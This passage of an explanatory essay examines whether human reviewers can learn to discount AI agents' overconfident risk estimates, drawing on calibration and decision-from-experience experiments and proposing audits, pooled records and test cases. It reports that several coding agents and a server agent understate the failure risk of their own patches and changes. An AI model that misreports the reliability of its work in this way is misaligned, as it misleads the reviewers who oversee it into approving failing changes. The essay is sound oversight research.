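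Dividing the squared error of the uncorrected forecast by the squared error of always stating the average gives a ratio that works for both dollars and probabilities. People are better off ignoring the forecast than believing it when the ratio is above 1. The ratios for the dot experiment come from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used to generate the AI's confidence.

| Forecast | Shift in log-odds | Error ratio | What people did |
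|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends, $200 too high | Does not apply | 0.3 | Corrected it once experienced |
| Overconfident AI, dots | 1.0 | 0.6 | Corrected most of it |
| Dividends, $400 too high | Does not apply | 1.0 | Failed to correct it |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, patches | 1.6 | 1.8 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5, patches | 1.4 | 1.8 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro, patches | 2.5 | 3.8 | Not tested |

People learned in the two cases with a ratio below 1 and failed in the one where it was about 1. If that pattern holds, reviewers would have trouble learning to correct any of the three coding agents. This is only a hypothesis, based on arithmetic on published figures from only three cases, and none of these researchers proposed or tested such a threshold. It doesn't require people to calculate squared errors, only to have a rough sense that the estimates weren't helping.

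On this view, the more informative a forecast is, the more biased it can be and still be useful. The dividend forecasts were so informative that they could be almost $400 too high before they became worse than a guess. The coding agents' estimates barely separated working patches from failing ones, so even a small bias would have made them worse than no estimate.

The engineer's server agent is a closer case. Of the 1,000 changes used to fit the correction formula, 12.6% failed. The agent's stated risks have a Brier score of 0.116, slightly worse than the 0.110 from giving every change a 12.6% risk. Correcting them improves the score to 0.105. The agent's uncorrected estimates therefore fail this test, even though their bias looked small when measured in standard deviations.

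Ignoring an estimate also does more harm in some cases than in others. Traders who ignored the $400 forecast had a typical error of $400, when it could have been about $42. A reviewer who ignored Gemini's estimates of its patches would lose almost nothing, though she would still need to learn that only 22% of the patches worked.

### A large shift and a reversed scale

Li and Steyvers's reversed AI is a counterexample to the hypothesis. Its error ratio was about 2.1, so people would have done much better to ignore its confidence than to believe it. Yet 56% of participants learned to use its confidence. They had two advantages that the traders lacked or only partly had: they saw the confidence figure on every trial, and they had no other information to use. The figures were also informative enough for an ideal observer to judge 97% of the answers correctly. The overconfident AI's figures were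 just as informative, and it was almost always right when it stated 90%, so participants who came to read 90% as 99% were correcting for it sensibly.

The other 44% failed to learn the reversed scale, but this is weak evidence about whether people can learn a large shift, because a shift leaves the agent's estimates in the right order. If the engineer has time to check only ten changes, she can choose the ten with the highest stated risk, however much the agent understates it, whereas the same method with a reversed scale would select the ten safest. In the log-odds formula, correcting a reversal means making w negative, while correcting a shift means changing b. The people who failed with the reversed AI changed b about as readily as the others.

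Gemini's average estimate suggests a shift of 2.5, which would turn a stated 99% into 89%. But only about 20% of the patches worked when Gemini's estimates were close to 100%. Its confidence had so little connection with success that the right correction is a w near zero. A reviewer who learned the average shift and applied it to every estimate would still be far too optimistic about most patches.

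### How to test whether size matters

Researchers could settle much of this with a longer version of the dot experiment. Each group would work with an AI whose confidence was too high by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 in log-odds, with everything else the same. The display would need to show confidence to the nearest 1%, because rounding to the nearest 10% would turn many of the most biased AI's figures into 100%.

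On each trial, participants would state how likely the AI was to be right, then see the outcome. This would measure each person's correction directly instead of inferring it from a market price. Half of each group would see the AI's confidence every time. The other half would have to pay a small fee to see it, as the traders did, but would see the outcome whether or not they paid.

The experiment should also run for several hundred trials, because a large shift might take longer to learn. In Li and Steyvers's model, someone with a w of 2.8 would need a b of about −7 to correct fully for a shift of 2.5. Participants started with a b of about 0.6, and each wrong answer lowered it by at most 0.46 on average. Reaching −7 would therefore take at least 17 wrong answers, even if each one were a complete surprise and no right answer raised b. The AI made only 25 mistakes in the session.

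The possible explanations predict different results:

| If the main problem is that people... | The experiment should find... |
|---|---|
| think the figures are useless | a sharp drop in learning at shifts above about 1.9 |
| stop looking at the figures | a drop only among people who have to pay to see them |
| doubt that others have made the correction | no drop, because everyone works alone |
| adjust too little | corrections that fall short at every size and don't shrink as the bias grows |
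| need more time | poor corrections after 50 trials that improve later |

At a shift of 1.9, the dot experiment's AI would become no more useful at face value than stating a 50% chance every time. This threshold would be lower for a less informative AI, at about 1.3 if an ideal observer could judge only 84% of the answers correctly. At a shift of 1.6, only the more informative AI's figures would therefore be useful at face value, although both AIs would have the same even-odds point. People would probably learn more slowly from the less informative AI anyway, so the researchers should also compare the two at a shift of 0.8, where both are useful. If usefulness is what matters, the difference in learning speed should be much larger at 1.6.

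At the end, participants could estimate how far the AI's confidence had been from its accuracy. Those who answered correctly but had not adjusted their estimates would have the problem Zonca and colleagues found, and seeing more outcomes might not help them. If only the people who paid to see the figures failed to learn, a company could help its reviewers by always showing them the agent's estimate beside the result.

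## Whether reviewers see enough outcomes to learn from

People can't learn to correct a bias from outcomes they never see. In the dot experiment, participants found out after every trial whether the AI had been right, and the traders saw a dividend every four minutes. An engineer who reviews server changes gets far less feedback. Most changes succeed even if the agent understates their risk, and she never finds out whether the ones she blocks would have failed. Some failures come to light weeks later, and the company may replace the agent before she has learned how much to discount its estimates.

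### How long a failure can take to appear

Suppose the agent estimates a 0.1% risk of failure for a kind of change, but 1% of such changes fail. A reviewer who approves 50 of them has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no failures, and one who approves 100 has a 37% chance. If the agent's estimate were correct, the chance of no failures in 100 approvals would be 90%, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the estimate is correct. At the 1% failure rate, a reviewer would need about 300 approvals for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

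When a failure does occur, it is strong evidence. A failure is ten times as likely if the real risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 0.1%, while a success is less likely by under 1%. It therefore takes about 250 successes to offset one failure, and an engineer's opinion of the agent may depend mainly on whether she was on shift when it failed.

Biases in the middle of the scale also take many outcomes to detect. Suppose an AI states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 140 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the outcomes are independent and the bias stays the same. By the same standard, it takes about 55 outcomes to tell a real risk of 10% from a stated 2%, and about 430 to tell a real risk of 1% from a stated 0.1%. These last two figures use exact probabilities because the usual approximation fails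 for rare events.

A reviewer would be right to discount the AI's estimates somewhat after the first failure, without waiting for statistical significance. But the people in the dot experiment saw 25 errors in 50 trials. At a real failure rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to approve about 2,500 changes to see 25 failures.

### Choices based on experienced risks

Psychologists distinguish decisions from experience, which rest on outcomes the person has seen, from decisions from description, which rest on stated odds. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) describes a 2003 experiment by Barron and Ido Erev in which people chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always took away 3 points. The other took away 32 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, which is slightly worse on average. People pressed the risky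 button 60% of the time.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave the same problem to two groups of 25 students. One group read the odds. The other could try both options for as long as they liked without losing anything, and then made one choice that counted. Among the students who read the odds, 36% chose the option that risked a large loss, compared with 72% of those who learned by trying.

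Over six such problems, the students who learned by trying made a median of only 15 presses, split about evenly between the two buttons. As a result, 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability would suggest. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen too few losses took the risk, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

Unrepresentative samples like this are normal when an event is rare. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a distribution in which something happens 10% of the time. The same numbers apply to 1,000 engineers who each approve 20 changes that the agent gives a 2% chance of failing but that really fail 10% of the time. The engineers would see two failures each on average, which matches the true rate, but 392 would see one or none, 285 would see two and 323 would see more. More engineers would therefore underestimate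 the risk than overestimate it.

Recent outcomes also counted for more. The second half of the outcomes a student had seen predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half predicted 59%. Rare failures usually aren't recent, so an engineer who last saw one four months ago may approve changes as if she had never seen one.

Researchers have argued about why people decide differently when they learn about risks from experience rather than from a description. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports that Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error alone explains the difference, with people responding sensibly to samples that happen to contain too few rare events. If so, a longer record would solve the problem.

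Later evidence mostly supports Fox and Hadar. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. When people decided for themselves how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. But some of the gap remained even when there was almost no sampling error.

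The gap also depended on the kind of choice. When people chose between a risky option and a safe one, it was about 20 percentage points and grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options were risky, it nearly disappeared on one of the two measures that Wulff and colleagues used. An engineer who can approve a change or leave the system alone is choosing between something like a risky option and a safe one, unless leaving a fault in place is also dangerous.

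Part of the gap may not be a mistake. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023) point out in *Sample decisions with description and experience* that people who read the odds usually get the true probabilities, while people who sample get only the frequencies in their sample. People who sample therefore have less reason to be confident that either option is better.

### Estimating a risk correctly and still taking it

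Even people who have seen plenty of failures may not act on them. Barron and Yechiam had 24 students choose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, two options with the same average loss. After each choice, the students saw the results of both options. In the second half, they also estimated the chance that the next round would bring the large loss.

Their estimates averaged 27%, well above the roughly 16% they had seen. Yet they chose the risky button 80% of the time in those same rounds. If the chance had really been 27%, that button would have lost them 5.4 points a round instead of 3. Of the 24 people, 15 both overestimated the risk and chose as if it were smaller than it was. A second experiment with 40 students and 400 rounds had a similar result. The students estimated the chance at 22% when it was really 15%, and they chose the risky button 81%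 of the time.

After a large loss, the students were less likely to take the risk in the next round (56% of the time, compared with 77% after a round without a loss), even though they thought another loss was less likely. So an engineer who has just seen a failure might become more careful for a few days without changing her view of the agent. She might also say, correctly, that the risk is 10% when the agent estimates 2%, but still approve changes as if it were 2%. The students had little reason to be careful, though, because the large loss cost them less than four US cents.

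An engineer also keeps seeing the agent's estimate while she collects outcomes that contradict it. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016) tested a similar conflict in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*. Participants chose 100 times between a guaranteed 2 points and a button that sometimes gave 5. For some participants, the button had a label with the wrong odds. The instructions warned that actual frequencies might differ from the labels, and participants saw the results of both options after every choice.

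When a button was labeled as paying 5 points 80% of the time but paid only 20% of the time, people still chose it in 31% of the last 20 rounds. People given a correct label chose it in 21% of those rounds, and people given no label in 16%. Most people had learned to avoid the button, but the false label still had some influence after 80 outcomes. In versions where believing the label would have lost people more points, its influence had disappeared by the end.

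The outcomes in this experiment obviously contradicted the false label, because a button that should have paid four times in five paid once in five. An agent that states a 0.1% risk when the real risk is 1% is wrong by a larger factor, but 99 of every 100 outcomes are what a reviewer would expect from that figure. The agent's figure would therefore probably lose less of its influence than the false label did.

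### Blocked changes have no outcomes

An engineer who blocks a change doesn't find out whether it would have failed. Wulff and colleagues call this partial feedback. With full feedback, people also see what the option they turned down would have paid. Barron and Yechiam's students and Weiss-Cohen's participants had full feedback. In the dot experiment, people learned whether the AI was right even when they had predicted that it was wrong.

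Take the earlier record of 1,000 changes, and suppose the engineer had blocked everything that the agent rated above 5%:

| Stated risk | Changes | Decision | Failures she would see | Failures if she approved everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | Approve | 18 | 18 |
| 2% | 400 | Approve | 40 | 40 |
| 5% | 200 | Approve | 38 | 38 |
| 10% | 100 | Block | None | 30 |

She could learn the right correction for the first three rows. A log-odds line through them predicts a failure rate of about 30% for the fourth, which happens to be correct, but her record contains no other support for that prediction. If the agent had taken special precautions with the changes it rated at 10%, and only 3 of the 100 would have failed, her record would look the same. She would keep blocking those changes even though 97 in every 100 were sound.

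As a reviewer learns, she may see the outcomes of fewer changes. Suppose she won't accept a real risk above 15%. Once she learns that changes the agent rates at 5% risk actually fail 19% of the time, she will start blocking them. If a later version of the agent is accurate when it rates a change at 5%, she won't see any of those changes succeed, because she blocks them. Her only clue would be that changes rated at 1% and 2% had started to fail less often.

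Reviewers who see outcomes only for the changes they approve also correct too much trust more readily than too much distrust. Suppose 100 engineers each stop approving some kind of change if at least two of the first five fail. If the real risk is 10%, about eight of them will stop, and they will never see the later successes that would have changed their minds. An engineer with a lucky start keeps approving, so she eventually sees failures and corrects her estimate.

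Her own judgement can also distort the record. In the earlier example, changes rated at 2% failed 4% of the time if they were routine and 28% if they affected a database. If the database changes worried her and she blocked them, she would conclude that a stated 2% means 4%. That is correct for the changes she approves, but a colleague who used her figure without sharing her worries would badly underestimate the risk of database changes. A formula fitted to her record would also underestimate it.

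### Late failures and unclear causes

Some faults take time to appear. A change might slowly use up a server's memory, or stop a backup that nobody needs until the next emergency. Suppose that 10 in every 100 changes that an agent rates at a 2% risk of failure actually fail, but only four of these failures show up the same night and the other six take two months. An engineer who judges the agent by the last few weeks will see a failure rate of 4% instead of 10%, so she will correct its estimates by too little. If she approves ten such changes a week, nearly 90 will go live before the first slow fault appears.

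She could avoid this by counting only changes more than two months old, but her record would then always be out of date. She would also need to know the agent's risk estimate for each change, and two months later she may not remember whether it was 2% or 10%. A log of each estimate, with the outcome added later, would solve that part of the problem.

In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020) compared immediate and late feedback in a simulated drone mission. The 105 students decided how often a drone should photograph each of ten road junctions, knowing that every flight had a 2% chance of crashing. One group saw the result of each flight before deciding on the next. The other planned the whole mission in advance and saw the results only at the end.

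The drone crashed for 53% of the first group and 69% of the second, a difference that could be chance (p is about 0.09 on a simple comparison). The first group also flew more rounds over each junction, 5.9 on average against 5.1, so immediate feedback didn't make them more cautious. Because the students already knew the risk, the experiment is weak evidence on whether people can learn about a bias from late outcomes. It does show how a small risk adds up, since five flights over each of the ten junctions carry a 64% chance of at least one crash. An engineer who approves 50 changes, each with a real risk of 2%, has the same chance of at least one failure.

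In other cases, engineers can see the failure but not what caused it. If they trace only half of the agent's failures back to its changes, a real failure rate of 10% will look like 5%. They could also make the opposite mistake and blame the agent for an outage it didn't cause. Confirmation bias, which Leong and Zaki found in people's trust in financial advisers, can affect judgments more when the cause is open to argument, because an engineer who likes the agent can suspect something else. And if nobody notices a failure, it goes into the record as a success, as uncorrected errors did on the accounting platform.

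When the outcome is unclear, a reviewer could investigate, but that doesn't always help. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then checked them online. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Checking made them more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones, whether or not they had the model's advice on how to check it.

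Recchia and colleagues also tested a possible remedy with 192 people who lacked the knowledge to answer difficult questions themselves. Some of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. An engineer who examines logs from her own system knows much more about the subject than these people did. Still, if she looks into a doubtful case and decides that the agent was right, she shouldn't count her judgment as an outcome.

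### When the agent changes

Even a good record may describe an agent the reviewer no longer uses. If she approves ten changes a week at each level of stated risk, she can collect the 55 outcomes needed to distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% risk in less than six weeks, but the 430 needed to distinguish 0.1% from 1% would take about ten months. If her company replaces its agent every six months, she would never see enough outcomes from one agent to distinguish the two lower risks.

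*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied how people react when an AI's confidence temporarily becomes unreliable. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then saw the result. For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide throughout. For another group, the AI behaved the same way except on questions 11 to 15, which it got wrong with high confidence.

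The five errors had a lasting effect. People who saw them bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the other group. Low confidence in right answers damaged people's trust less than confident errors did.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
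|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After nine errors, people gradually got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they hardly raised their bets. They seem to have relearned how to read the AI's confidence faster than they became willing to rely on the AI again. A reviewer might likewise relearn to judge an agent's estimates well but still insist on extra checks.

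Because of this caution, people who saw five errors earned about 4.0 cents per question afterwards, compared with 5.2 in the group that saw no errors. They could safely have bet the maximum whenever the AI stated more than 55% confidence, because outside the bad patch those answers were always right. But they couldn't know that the bad patch was over, and since it was the same AI, they had good reason to suspect another one.

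An announced update is different because it gives reviewers a reason to start afresh, though they may not do so completely. In another version of the experiment, the AI made confident errors only on mathematics or only on trivia, and people lowered their bets on both, by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and 0.53 cents on the other. If distrust spreads from one subject area to another, it could also spread from one version of an agent to the next, especially if the name stays the same. That would be useful if the new version had the same bias, but harmful otherwise.

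### Where more outcomes could come from

Pooling records is the easiest way to spot rare failures. If ten engineers each approve 50 changes, and each change has a real failure risk of 1%, any one engineer has a 61% chance of seeing no failures, but the chance that all ten see none is only 0.7%. Reading the pooled results may also help reviewers take a rare failure seriously, since students in Hertwig and colleagues' study were half as likely to risk the large loss when they read the odds as when they learned them by trying.

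The pooled records should contain outcomes rather than opinions, because opinions can pass on one group's optimism, as Leong and Zaki's star ratings did. If one faulty component causes eight failures in a night, the pool contains fewer independent facts than it seems to. And if all ten engineers block the same kinds of change, the pool will contain no outcomes for those changes.

The company could audit a random sample of the blocked changes. It might take the 100 changes rated at 10% and run 20 of them in a copy of the system. If 30% of such changes would fail, it should see about six failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in a thousand. Six failures in 20 would put the real rate between about 12% and 54%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out 3%. The 20 have to be chosen at random, because an engineer who picks the ones that look safest will make the record depend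 on her judgement again. The copy may also miss failures that occur only under real traffic.

Thorough checks of a random sample of *approved* changes would similarly help with slow and hidden faults. In both cases, someone should write down the totals. The students in Barron and Yechiam's study saw the result of every option they turned down, as reviewers would with a perfect audit, and their estimates of the risk were still far off.

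Test cases with known answers can show reviewers outcomes before an agent works on a live system. They can include dangerous changes that no one would approve, and reviewers see each outcome immediately and know its cause. People learned from the dot experiment, which was in effect a set of 50 test cases, but the ten practice photos in the city-picture experiment weren't enough. The 100 coding tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used could give reviewers a similar record for real agents, if the reviewers' own work resembles those tasks.

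Training cases should fail about as often as real ones. If a company speeds up the training by choosing cases so that half of them fail, reviewers will learn the wrong correction. Suppose that one in ten changes rated at 2% fails in practice, but half of them fail in the training set. The odds of failure in training are then nine times too high. A formula can divide them by nine, but a reviewer who has learned by experience that 2% means 50% will block nearly everything. At the real failure rate, 50 training cases rated at 2% would include only about five failures.

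Of these sources, only test cases can also be used on the day a company installs a new agent. With about 70 cases that the new version rates at 2%, the company could usually tell, by the same statistical standard as before, whether the real risk is still 10% or has fallen to 2%.
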